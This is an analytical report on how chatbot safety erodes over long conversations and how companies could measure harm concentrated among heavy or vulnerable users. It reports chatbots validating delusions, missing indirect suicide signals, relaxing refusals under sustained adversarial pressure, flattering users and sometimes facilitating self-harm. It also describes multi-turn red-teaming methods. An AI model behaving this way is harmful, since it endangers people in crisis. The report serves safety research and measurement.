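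Safety scores tended to worsen as the conversations went on, and worsened fastest for users with mania or psychosis. But some conversations stayed safe, and others got worse and then recovered. Newer models were safer than older ones, except for Grok 4, which had the worst score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best, though it may have had an advantage because it also simulated the users.

*TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) tested three small open-source mental health chatbots. When asked directly about suicide in 50 single prompts, the chatbots gave appropriate crisis resources 92%, 88% and 85% of the time. All three failed when a simulated patient revealed suicidal thoughts indirectly over several turns. In one exchange, the patient says at turn 5 that everyone would be better off without them, and at turn 12 that they see no point in continuing. In the published excerpt, the chatbot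 calls these feelings understandable and the patient's exhaustion valid, but never asks about suicide.

The researchers used a search algorithm to look for conversations that went wrong, and it found 67 distinct paths to failure. This shows that the failures are possible but not how common they are, because the algorithm concentrated on the paths that seemed most likely to lead to failure.

Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, tested DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 with 50 simulated patients in conversations of up to 20 turns. When the patients followed a planned path, the chatbots crossed a boundary in 87.3% of conversations, on average at turn 9.2. When the patients adapted their tactics to the replies, the chatbots did so in 88%, but on average at turn 4.6. About half of the breaches were unjustified promises, such as telling an anxious person that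 they would definitely be fine. Such promises can make anxiety worse over time, but they are much less serious than approving of self-harm, which was rarer.

The safety of strong models sometimes barely declined. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models in three-turn Japanese conversations designed to draw out unethical medical advice. The median safety score fell over the three turns from about 9.5 out of 10 to 6.5 and then 5.5. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed above 9 throughout, and GPT-5 stayed between 8 and 9. Some models specially trained for medicine ended below 4.

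### Other reasons for more failures

The share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply rises with length even if each reply is as safe as the last. If all three replies in TAF-MED had failed independently at the first reply's rate of 26.4%, about 60% of conversations would have contained unsafe guidance. The observed rate of 71.6% is therefore weak evidence of a decline. Comparing individual replies gives much stronger evidence, since 26.4% of first replies were unsafe and 63.0% of second replies were.

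Cheng and colleagues found a failure rate of 87.3%, and on the planned path the average breach came at turn 9.2. A chatbot with a constant 9.8% chance of crossing a boundary at each turn would fail in the same share of 20-turn conversations, but its average breach would come earlier, at about turn 7.3. The later timing suggests that the risk rose as the conversation went on.

When the patients adapted, the average breach came at turn 4.6. It would have come at about turn 7.2 if the risk had been the same at every turn. Either the risk was highest early on, or some patients were much harder to answer safely than others and their conversations failed first.

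Even a real rise in risk may come from harder questions rather than conversation length. On the planned path, the patients started with everyday worries and worked up to the requests most likely to cause a breach. Liu and colleagues' example starts with a harmless academic question and ends with an openly harmful request. The model might have failed just as badly if that request had come first. Testers could check this by giving the same model the final request in a new conversation.

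TAF-MED has a subtler version of this problem. Explaining what doctors prescribe for an abscess is usually fine, but it is unsafe here because the user said one message earlier that they would act on the answer without seeing a doctor. The models ignored that statement, and this kind of failure can happen in a very short conversation.

Averages for later turns can also mislead because some conversations have already ended. In *SIM-UT* (2026), a test of medical chatbots on WhatsApp, simulated patients had up to ten turns, but a conversation could end sooner if the chatbot passed the patient to a clinician. Suppose a chatbot recognises half of the emergencies immediately and passes those patients on. The only emergencies left in later turns will be the ones it missed, so its average safety will appear to fall even though its replies have not got worse.

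Ending conversations after a failure can make risk appear to rise less steeply than it does. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the simulated user could stop once it judged that the chatbot had broken a policy. This removed some of the worst conversations from the later turns, so risk may have risen more steeply than they measured.

With real users, bad replies may also make conversations longer. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations were about twice as long when the chatbot professed love or close friendship, or misrepresented its sentience or abilities. Such claims may keep people talking, or people who are already deeply attached may both talk longer and prompt the chatbot to say such things. In either case, comparing long conversations with short ones would exaggerate how much length itself reduces safety.

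### The same message after a longer history

A better experiment keeps the user's last message the same and changes only how much of the earlier conversation the model sees. *DelusionEval* (2026) did this with 589 chat histories from 18 people who reported delusional spirals while using chatbots. Current models wrote the next reply. When the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time. They failed 41.1% of the time when the same histories included another 350 earlier messages.

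This is the strongest evidence that a long history can make a chatbot less safe, because each model had one chance to fail, no conversations could drop out, and the final message was no harder in the longer version. In the same study, models that were newer, larger, or reasoned before answering were not reliably safer.

We can't estimate how often this happens to users in general from eighteen people who had bad experiences. The longer histories also contained more of the user's delusions and more of the original chatbot's replies, so the extra failures may have come from the messages' content rather than their number. The researchers could test this by adding 350 messages about harmless topics such as cooking.

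*Lost in Delusion* (2026) instead keeps conversations the same length and changes their content. Each of its 30 simulated users becomes more distressed over 16 turns, and the risk of harm appears in the last four. In one of the two versions, the user also has a delusional belief. Both versions have the same length and schedule of distress, so a difference in safety between them must come from the delusion or the way it changes the conversation.

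*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tests models in conversations of up to 101 messages, in which a simulated user keeps pressing for something harmful. Every model that initially refused became substantially more likely to comply, and safety kept declining in the longer conversations. But the researchers say their results do not show that the accumulated conversation history was the only cause. A user who makes 50 attempts may also find a more persuasive argument than one who makes five.

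Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, tested how chatbots reply to a user who believes reality is a computer simulation. They compared replies to a first message, after 50 turns, and after 116 turns, according to 404 Media. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini did worst, while the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better. PC Gamer quotes Nicholls as calling the reinforcement of delusions "a preventable alignment failure, not an inherent property of the technology". The differences between models support this, although a model that handles one delusion well may still fail with another.

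Models can also differ in how their responses change as a user's condition worsens. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), a simulated user progresses from mildly odd experiences to psychosis. Only Gemini got steadily better at recognising the decline. The others alternately improved and worsened, so a check at a single point could have found them at their best or their worst.

### What Anthropic's and OpenAI's own tests show

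Anthropic publishes separate results for single messages and whole conversations about suicide and self-harm. It also makes Claude continue real conversations that users had shared as feedback, in which older Claude models had sometimes responded poorly. Anthropic reported these scores around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025:

| Appropriate responses | Single messages with clear risk | Simulated conversations | Continued real conversations |
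|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The newer Opus was 1.4 percentage points better than the older one on single messages, 30 points better in simulated conversations, and 55 points better in continued real conversations. The single-message scores alone show little of this improvement, or of how badly the older model could do.

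Anthropic used the same method to test whether its models would correct themselves after flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. Opus 4.5 did so appropriately in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic did not select conversations with bad replies for this test, so some may have needed no correction, but Haiku's higher score suggests that Opus missed many chances to correct itself. Anthropic attributes the difference to a trade-off with warmth, and says Haiku's pushback could feel excessive. Making a chatbot more pleasant to talk to may therefore also make it slower to correct a user it has misled.

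Newer Claude models do extremely well on single messages about suicide and self-harm but much worse in conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) gives results with and without the system prompt, the standing instructions Claude receives on claude.ai. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards.

| Appropriate responses | Single messages, no system prompt | Conversations, no system prompt | Conversations on claude.ai |
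|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.67% | 54% (± 14) | Not available there |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.34% | 58% (± 14) | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.28% | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.30% | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |

Anthropic counts a conversation as appropriate only if Claude behaved appropriately throughout, so some of the drop from 99.30% to 60% comes from Claude having more chances to fail. But if each reply independently had a 99.30% chance of passing, a conversation's chance of passing would fall to 60% only after about 73 replies. Unless the test conversations were that long, something else must explain much of the drop. The simulated users may have been harder to answer well than the single messages, the graders may have expected more, or Claude may have got worse as the conversations went on.

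The system prompt raised Fable 5.1's score from 60% to 94%, so the model can handle most of these conversations with the right instructions. Anthropic had reported in June that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did worse in some discussions of suicide and self-harm, and said that updates to the system prompt largely fixed the problem. People who use Claude through another company's app may not get this protection, because that company writes its own system prompt. Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable safeguards.

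Anthropic has changed its tests since Opus 4.5 scored 86%, so these results do not show that Claude has become less safe. *Section 8*, a third-party summary, gives scores of 64% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 94% for Claude Mythos Preview, and attributes the improvement to updated graders. Still, when reviewing harmful requests generally, Anthropic's experts found that in long conversations Mythos 5.1 "sometimes relaxed a line it had already drawn", which is the behaviour TAF-MED measures.

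OpenAI's best-known figure on this question is harder to interpret. In October 2025, OpenAI said its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations". It had tested them on difficult conversations based on real situations, and a chart caption says the users asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide. The announcement doesn't say how long the conversations were, how many there were, or what counted as reliable.

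If 95% is the share of conversations with no failure, it is a good result on a hard test. But if it is the share of replies that passed, and failures were independent, fewer than 1% of conversations with 100 replies would be free of failures. OpenAI might also have graded only the last reply, as it does in its Production Benchmarks. According to the caption, the new model's safety "holds up better" than before, but the caption doesn't specify how much safety still declines. A model that reliably withholds instructions for suicide may also still encourage a delusion or make someone more dependent on it.

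### Why earlier messages might weaken safeguards

If a conversation includes several replies in which the chatbot agreed that the neighbours were spying on the user, another such reply is a natural way for the language model to continue the text. The earlier replies act as examples of how this chatbot talks. Anthropic similarly says that its continued conversations are difficult because Claude treats the earlier dialogue as its own and tries to be consistent with it.

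Sinha and colleagues made models less accurate at arithmetic by planting wrong answers in the conversation history, which is direct evidence that a model's earlier replies affect its later ones. The evidence on safety is less direct. Jamil and Schmitt point out that each model in their test saw its own first reply, so differences in the wording of those replies may have affected later ones. They suggest giving every model the same safe first reply to measure how much the follow-up question alone weakens the safeguards.

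Agreement can also build up through the user's responses. In one of Weilnhammer and colleagues' examples, a chatbot accepts a user's belief that the neighbours are watching. The user feels understood and offers a more elaborate interpretation, the chatbot accepts that too, and the user becomes more certain. The chatbot may have been equally agreeable throughout, while the beliefs it agreed with became more dangerous.

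Researchers can't study this loop properly with a fixed script, because the user has to change in response to the chatbot. Simulated users can change, but only in ways that the researchers consider realistic or that the model playing the user is likely to generate. Chandra and colleagues' simulated patients, for example, become less distressed after empathic replies and more distressed after dismissive ones. This assumption is reasonable, but some real people may become more hopeless when a chatbot keeps telling them that their hopelessness makes sense.

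The other explanation is that chatbots sometimes fail to connect signs of risk that appear in different messages. In TAF-MED, many models seemed to answer the latest question on its own, even though all the information they needed was still in the conversation. The chatbots in *TherapyProbe* also failed to connect indirect signs of suicidal thoughts. This failure can become more common as conversations grow longer because there is more to connect, even if the chatbot has made no earlier mistakes.

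These explanations suggest different remedies. Starting a new conversation would remove the bad examples and anything else that might lead the chatbot to respond unsafely, but it would also remove the message in which the user revealed a plan to self-treat or die. A company could try starting a new conversation with a short summary of the risk, then test whether the chatbot does better than with the full history or with none.

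### From hours to months

Most of these tests last between 3 and 20 turns. Psychosis-bench, introduced in *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), uses 12, and *SIM-UT* still stopped at 10 in October 2026. The pace the Raines allege works out to about 325 turns a day between Adam and ChatGPT near the end of his life. At that pace, even the 116 turns in Nicholls and colleagues' test would take about a third of a day, and the 350 messages added in *DelusionEval* would take just over half a day.

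We can't simply extrapolate these test results to several months. If the failure rate in *DelusionEval* kept rising by 11.1 percentage points every 350 messages, it would reach 100% after about 2,200 extra messages, or less than four days of messages at that pace. That seems implausible. The rate might level off, perhaps because the model can't use old messages well or because new topics crowd out the harmful ones. It might also rise suddenly if the user's condition deteriorates. A test that stops after 20 turns is too short to show which of these happens.

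Simulated conversations also leave out what happens between messages. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes a simulated user who told ChatGPT they were calling a crisis line, then that they were in an ambulance, then that they had reached the hospital, apparently in real time. ChatGPT responded positively to each step. A real crisis may unfold over weeks, during which someone loses sleep, stops seeing friends or gets help. Adding more messages to a simulation doesn't by itself reproduce what happens between them.

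People who use a chatbot for months usually have many separate conversations. Starting a new one might restore the safeguards by removing the old messages. But if the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, it may carry over a user's delusion, or its own supposed friendship with the user, without the warning signs that came with them. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested ChatGPT through both its ordinary interface and direct access to the model, in 56 conversations of 20 turns. The researchers suspect that memory makes chatbots more likely to reinforce delusions, but they could not test this.

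## How far harm is concentrated in a few users

Few people talk to a chatbot for hours a day over several months, so even if doing so is dangerous, most users may face little risk. To measure how unevenly harm is distributed, researchers have to follow individual users and record what happens to each. Only the companies that run chatbots have the data to do this across a whole service, and OpenAI has published one detailed study.

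### ChatGPT's heaviest users

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They used the classifiers to detect 25 emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT using a pet name. They focused on people who spoke to ChatGPT aloud through its Advanced Voice Mode, and compared a random sample with "power users", who had been among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

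They then ranked about 6,000 power users by how often each cue appeared in their conversations. Most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The cues appeared regularly among the top tenth, and a few people had them in more than half of their conversations. Emotional use was concentrated even within a group chosen for heavy use. Phang and colleagues warned that any effects on so few people "may not be noticeable when averaging or sampling across the whole platform".

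An emotional cue isn't a harm, and someone who seeks support may well benefit from it. The researchers also tracked power users for up to three months. For most, the cues became rarer or stayed about as common, but for a small group they became more common. The data couldn't show whether ChatGPT or something else in these people's lives was responsible.

The same team ran a randomised trial, described in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 2,539 people, and 981 completed the trial. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice personalities, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

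Most participants did little more than the minimum, averaging 5.3 minutes a day. By the end of the trial, those who used ChatGPT most were socialising less and had become more emotionally dependent on it and more compulsive in their use. But the top tenth of the 981 participants is only 98 people, and the top 1% is ten. Even the heaviest user averaged just 28 minutes a day, whereas the Raines say their son was spending 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT. The trial therefore provides evidence about moderately heavy use but little about extreme cases.

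### The chat logs of people who became delusional

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers some of those extreme cases. Its 19 participants, or their relatives, supplied 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations. The researchers found some participants by advertising a survey between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that AI has harmed them. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, so no one can use the sample to estimate how often heavy users become delusional.

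Even in this group, a few people account for much of the data. The longest log has 121,415 messages, or 31% of the total, and the two longest together have 48%. The median log has 12,062 messages and the shortest has 125. A percentage of all messages therefore largely reflects two people's conversations. The researchers avoid this in some charts by averaging within each participant first.

A message rate can also reveal little about people in serious trouble. The researchers confirmed by hand that 69 messages expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, about 0.04% of all the participants' messages. One of the 19 participants died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. OpenAI estimated the rate for ChatGPT as a whole at 0.05%. On this measure, a group who reported serious harm would look no worse than ChatGPT's users in general, though the methods differ and the researchers' strict threshold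 probably missed some messages.

The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases. In 9.9%, or about seven cases, they encouraged or facilitated it.

Later studies have reused much of this material. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people recruited in the same ways in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, and *DelusionEval* appears to draw on 18 of those people. Agreement between these studies would therefore be weaker confirmation than if each had found its own participants.

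The best-known transcript belongs to Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner who came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics with ChatGPT. Nolan (2025) reports in Fortune that the conversation ran to more than a million words and 300 hours. Milton (2026) says in *Man vs. Machine* that the delusion lasted three weeks, which would mean Brooks chatted for about 14 hours a day. FlowingData (2025), linking to a New York Times analysis of the chat, puts it at 90,000 words, perhaps because it counts only what Brooks wrote. Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs* that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, began to doubt his own expertise after reading the transcript.

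Unlike a prevalence figure, a transcript like this shows who introduced each idea and how the chatbot responded when the user had doubts. But Brooks later helped connect the delusion researchers with participants, some of whom had already appeared in the press. The famous cases and the academic samples therefore overlap, and neither shows how many similar cases went unreported.

### Why prevalence figures can't show concentration

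OpenAI's estimates imply that users whose messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania send about four such messages a week on average. If 1,000 of these users send 4,000 such messages in a week, each might send four, or 990 might send one each while the other ten send 301 each. In the second case, 1% of the group accounts for about 75% of the messages. The share of all users affected and the share of all messages showing these signs are the same in both cases.

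Weekly figures also don't show whether the same people are affected each week. If the 0.07% of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week were the same people all year, the annual figure would also be 0.07%. If they were different people every week, it would be 3.6%, or about 33 million of ChatGPT's 900 million users. The first case would call for sustained help for a fairly small group, while the second would mean that many users have a brief episode. OpenAI could tell which is closer to the truth by checking how many of one week's affected accounts appear again in later weeks.

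### Whether long use causes distress

Long use might make people unwell, or people who are already unwell might talk for longer. If both are true, each could make the other worse. The trial by Fang and colleagues can't settle this, because participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the daily minimum. In March 2025 the researchers reported that voice users fared somewhat better than text users. But the abstract of a later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, although people who chose to use the chatbot more still did worse.

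ChatGPT use and socialising may have influenced each other in the trial. People who socialised less at the start tended to use ChatGPT more (a correlation of −0.09), and those who used it more tended to socialise less by the end (−0.217). Both relationships are weak, and differences in usage account for less than 5% of the variation in how participants' socialising changed, so time spent is a poor guide to who will do badly. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes similarly found in a survey of 404 regular users of companion chatbots that usage did not directly predict loneliness.

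Following people for longer helps to establish whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. Those who increased their social use of chatbots later felt more emotionally isolated, and those who felt less socially connected later used chatbots more. But chatbot use did not predict a later fall in social connection, which the researchers consider the broader and more stable measure. The study's evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use therefore looks somewhat stronger than its evidence that chatbot use leads to loneliness. *Anxiety and Depression Associated With the Dependent Use of Generative AI* cites a study in which students' anxiety and depression also predicted later dependence on AI, mainly among those who used it for escape or company.

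*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had kept up intensive or companionship-oriented use had slightly lower well-being and spent less time with others in person. But the follow-up survey measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being at the same time, so it can't show which changed first. It also lost 63% of the original participants. If the people who fared worst were the least likely to reply, the results underrepresent the users most relevant to measuring concentrated harm.

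Randomised experiments give better evidence about cause. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked AI assistants for 625 ChatGPT users, some for two weeks and the rest for one day. The longer break reduced loneliness by about 0.1 standard deviations, a small effect, and increased in-person social interaction. Because users were assigned to groups at random, lonely people's preference for chatbots can't explain the difference. However, participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness, so their expectations may have affected their answers.

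The benefit was no larger for people who normally spent more time with AI each day, although it was larger for those with older accounts. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. This suggests that some mild social harm may be spread across ordinary users rather than concentrated in the heaviest. However, Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users.

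In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of an open model to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to a version of it every weekday for four weeks. Those with the relationship-seeking versions had no better or worse emotional or social health on average, but they became more attached to the chatbot.

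Kirk and colleagues also tracked how each person changed, and classed 23% as showing signs of dependency because they grew sadder about conversations ending while liking the chatbot less. Chance alone might produce a similar figure, because the researchers sorted people into four groups by whether each of these two trends rose or fell, and random fluctuations might put about a quarter of people in each group. A more informative result is that for every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking chatbot rather than a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the dependency pattern. So a design choice can affect a minority even when average well-being doesn't change, although this pattern is far milder than a delusion or a suicidal crisis.

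Researchers can't ethically run the decisive experiment on delusions, which would assign some people to a chatbot that encourages delusions. Mehta and colleagues instead used the order of messages in the chat logs. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this effect fades over time. The model fitted the logs much better when it allowed the chatbot to influence the user as well as the user to influence the chatbot.

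A user's delusional message had the larger immediate effect, but this faded quickly, and after about two more turns the chatbot's effect on the user was larger. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the greatest cumulative influence, because they kept making its later messages more delusional.

This is some of the best available evidence that users and chatbots can reinforce each other's delusions, but the order of the messages alone doesn't prove that one caused another. A manic episode or several nights without sleep could make a person write stranger messages and also become more delusional later, whatever the chatbot said. The labels could also exaggerate the effect, because the language model that labelled each message was also given the three before it. A delusional reply from the chatbot may have made the model more likely to label the user's next message as delusional.

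Doctors who know a patient's history can weigh other causes. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors, not the main cause. Case reports like this one can suggest how a chatbot might make an illness worse, but as *The Parallel Consultation* points out, they can't establish that it did. To establish that, researchers would need to compare many similar patients who used chatbots in different ways.

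A company can report failures before this dispute is settled. If a user who was already delusional asks whether the neighbours are spying on them and the chatbot says yes, the reply is a failure whatever caused the delusion. The company needs evidence about cause only to say how much harm its failures did.

### What lawsuits and press cases can show

The Raine case involves the same dispute about causation. OpenAI says Adam told ChatGPT that he'd had suicidal thoughts for years before he first used it. If that is true, ChatGPT didn't start those thoughts, but it could still have made them worse. A court has to judge what happened to one person, and it can use school records, medical history and witnesses, evidence that studies of transcripts don't have.

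Lawsuits can also reveal what a company knew. The public would probably never have learned that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages if his parents had not sued. One well-documented failure is enough to disprove a claim that a safeguard always works.

But the number of cases is a poor guide to the number of people harmed. Many people who were harmed will never sue or speak to a reporter, perhaps because they still believe the delusion or because their families never find the chats. Some allegations may also turn out to be wrong. Brooks is now suing OpenAI, and *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* mentions seven lawsuits filed against the company in November 2025 alone. Even with hundreds of lawsuits, we couldn't work out whether the risk to heavy users is one in a hundred or one in a million, because nobody outside the company knows how many people used ChatGPT in a similar way.

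Litigation might help supply that number. Lawyers could ask how many other accounts had at least 377 self-harm flags over a similar period, which would show whether Adam's account was almost unique or one of thousands. They could also ask how many of those users received help.

### How companies could report concentration

An obvious measure is the share of serious failures borne by the worst-affected 1% of users. Consider again the 100,000 users who receive 10,000 failures in a month, either at random or all among the same 100 people. Suppose the same pattern continues the following month:

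| | Failures fall at random | Failures fall on the same 100 users |
|---|---|---|
| Share of this month's failures borne by the worst-affected 1% | 15% | 100% |
| Share of next month's failures borne by those same users | 1% | 100% |
| Chance that an affected user has another failure next month | 9.5% | 100% |

In the random case, the worst-affected 1% of users have 15% of the failures by chance. This figure becomes useless when failures are rarer, because if fewer than 1% of users have any failure, the worst-affected 1% will always have all of them, even if failures are random. This would happen with almost any weekly measure of failures involving delusions, because possible signs of psychosis or mania are so rare.

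Companies can avoid both problems by choosing the group before counting the failures, as in the second row. They could take the users with the most failures in one month and report that group's share of the next month's failures. Or they could take the 1% of users who send the most messages, but then they should also publish the group's share of messages. If these users send 20% of messages and receive 20% of failures, they get more failures only because they send more messages. If they receive 60% of failures, something about them or their conversations makes the chatbot less safe.

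Repeat failures are easier to explain to the public. A company could report how many users had a second serious failure within 30 days of the first, and how long the failures continued after its software first flagged the account. The second figure would be especially useful because it covers people the company had a chance to help.

Reporting results by vulnerability would show who these people are. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) reports them this way for simulated users. When the simulated user was thinking about suicide, general-purpose chatbots averaged 6.8 warning signs per conversation with an elderly widow and 2.5 with a young man, a gap that an average over all users would hide. The rates for individual combinations of user and platform are rough, because each combination had only ten trials at each stage of the crisis.

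A company usually has no diagnoses for its real users, so it must infer vulnerability from what they write. If it uses the same messages to identify vulnerable people and to count failures, the two measurements won't be independent. For example, a chatbot that encourages delusions could make more users look vulnerable. It would be better to classify people by their messages in one month and count failures in the next. The company should also report how many vulnerable people its classifier probably misses.

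Tracking people in this way raises serious privacy concerns, particularly when the records are about suicide or psychosis. OpenAI limited the intrusion in the study of power users. Its software linked each conversation's results to an internal user identifier for up to three months, but it stored only the classifiers' labels, and no person read the conversations. The same method could count repeated failures. To check the classifiers, people could read a small sample of conversations from users who had agreed to this.

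## Whether rare failures can be measured precisely enough to report

A company that finds no serious failures in a sample of conversations can only set an upper limit on the failure rate. If each conversation independently fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. Someone who reads 1,000 conversations and finds no failures can rule out rates above about 0.3%. To rule out rates above 1 in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 conversations without a failure.

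Finding a few failures leaves a lot of uncertainty too. In the audit of Ash, three failures in 20,000 conversations gave a rate of 0.015%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.003% to 0.044%, or about 30 to 440 failures per million conversations. All three failures happened in September, but there would have been a one in eight chance of that even if the true rate had stayed the same from September to December.

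Precision depends mostly on how many failures the testers find. With ten failures, the confidence interval runs from about half the estimate to nearly double it. With 100, it extends about 20% either way. At Ash's estimated failure rate, finding 100 would take about 670,000 conversations. OpenAI had a similar difficulty with its small online trials of GPT-5.1, which compared two models with their predecessors in three sensitive areas. It had high statistical confidence in only one of the six results.

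ChatGPT easily has enough users to supply 300,000 conversations, but people can't read that many every time a company updates a model. The company therefore needs software to find the failures, and that software makes mistakes.

### Detectors and false alarms

A detector's sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of unaffected people it correctly leaves alone. Suppose that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimated, and that a detector has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. Among a million users, it will flag 630 of the 700 real cases, along with 999 people who show no such signs. Only about 39% of its flags are right, and the apparent prevalence is 0.16%, more than double the true figure. Small changes in specificity make a large difference:

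| Specificity | Real cases flagged, per million users | False alarms, per million users | Flags that are right | Apparent prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% | 1.06% |
| 99.9% | 630 | 999 | 39% | 0.16% |
| 99.99% | 630 | 100 | 86% | 0.07% |

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its estimates that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. It did not publish the detector's sensitivity or specificity with the estimates, so outsiders can't tell how far the 0.07% might be from the true figure.

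A company that knows its detector's error rates can correct for them:

true prevalence = (apparent prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example above, this correction turns the apparent rate of 0.163% back into the true rate of 0.07%. But if the company took the specificity to be 99.85% instead of 99.9%, it would calculate a rate of 0.014%, a fifth of the true figure. To measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points, it would need about 380,000 conversations it already knew were free of the problem.

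Heavy users also get more false alarms. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one message in 10,000. Someone who sends 26 messages a week, about the average for ChatGPT in July 2025, has a 0.26% chance of being wrongly flagged that week. Someone who sends 325 a day, roughly Adam Raine's pace by his parents' figures, has a 20% chance. If a company counted everyone with at least one flag, its heaviest users would appear to be in trouble more often than others even if they weren't.

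Requiring several flags for the same person would remove many of these errors. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Allan Brooks. Random errors would rarely produce that pattern, but some errors aren't random. A novelist writing a psychotic character might set off a detector every day for months.

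People can remove false alarms by reading the flagged conversations. Stamatis and colleagues report that in the September batch of the Ash audit, psychologists found no risk in 231 of the 276 conversations they read (84%). In December, under the stricter rule for review, they found no risk in 33 of 68 (49%). The stricter rule greatly reduced the amount of reading, but confirmed risks also fell from 45 to 35, and some of that drop may have been real cases that no psychologist saw.

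Reading only the flagged conversations doesn't show which failures the software missed. About 19,200 of Ash's 20,000 conversations never met the language model's threshold. If the psychologists had read a random 1,000 of these and found no failures, the 19,200 could still have contained nearly 60, compared with the three the audit found. To rule out even four failures, they would have had to read more than half of the 19,200.

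### Disagreement among experts

Expert reviewers also make mistakes, or at least disagree. OpenAI's clinicians agreed on only 71% to 77% of the replies they reviewed. If we assume that each reply has a right answer and that the clinicians are equally accurate and make independent errors, each was right about 82% to 87% of the time.

A clinician who misjudges 15% of good replies and 15% of bad ones is accurate enough for comparing two models on hard cases, but not for measuring a rare failure. If 1% of replies are failures, the clinician will reject nearly 16% of all replies, and about 95% of those rejections will be mistakes. A majority vote of three such clinicians would still misjudge about 6% of replies, assuming their errors are independent.

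These figures probably understate how often clinicians would agree about ordinary conversations, because OpenAI gave them difficult ones. Agreement also depends on the question. The psychologists in the Ash audit agreed on 97% of cases, but they only had to decide whether a conversation contained a risk and whether Ash had offered crisis resources. Narrow questions like these produce more reliable figures but leave out most of what can go wrong. For broader questions, a company could publish one rate for replies that every reviewer rejected and another for replies that at least one reviewer rejected. Readers could then see from the gap how much the failure rate depends on judgement.

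### Why replies from one conversation are not independent

The 3/n rule can be badly wrong if failures cluster. Take the earlier example of 100,000 users who receive 100 replies each, with all 10,000 failures going to 100 of them. A company that samples 1,000 users and grades all their replies has a 37% chance of including none of those 100. It would then find no failures in 100,000 replies, and the rule would give an upper limit of 0.003%, though the true rate is 0.1%, more than 30 times as high. The company should have applied the rule to its 1,000 users, which would have shown only that failures affect fewer than about 0.3% of users.

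Clustered standard errors correct for this when failures are less concentrated. A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one sample to the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this formula for test questions that come in related groups, and it applies equally to replies that come in conversations:

clustered error = √[ SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ]

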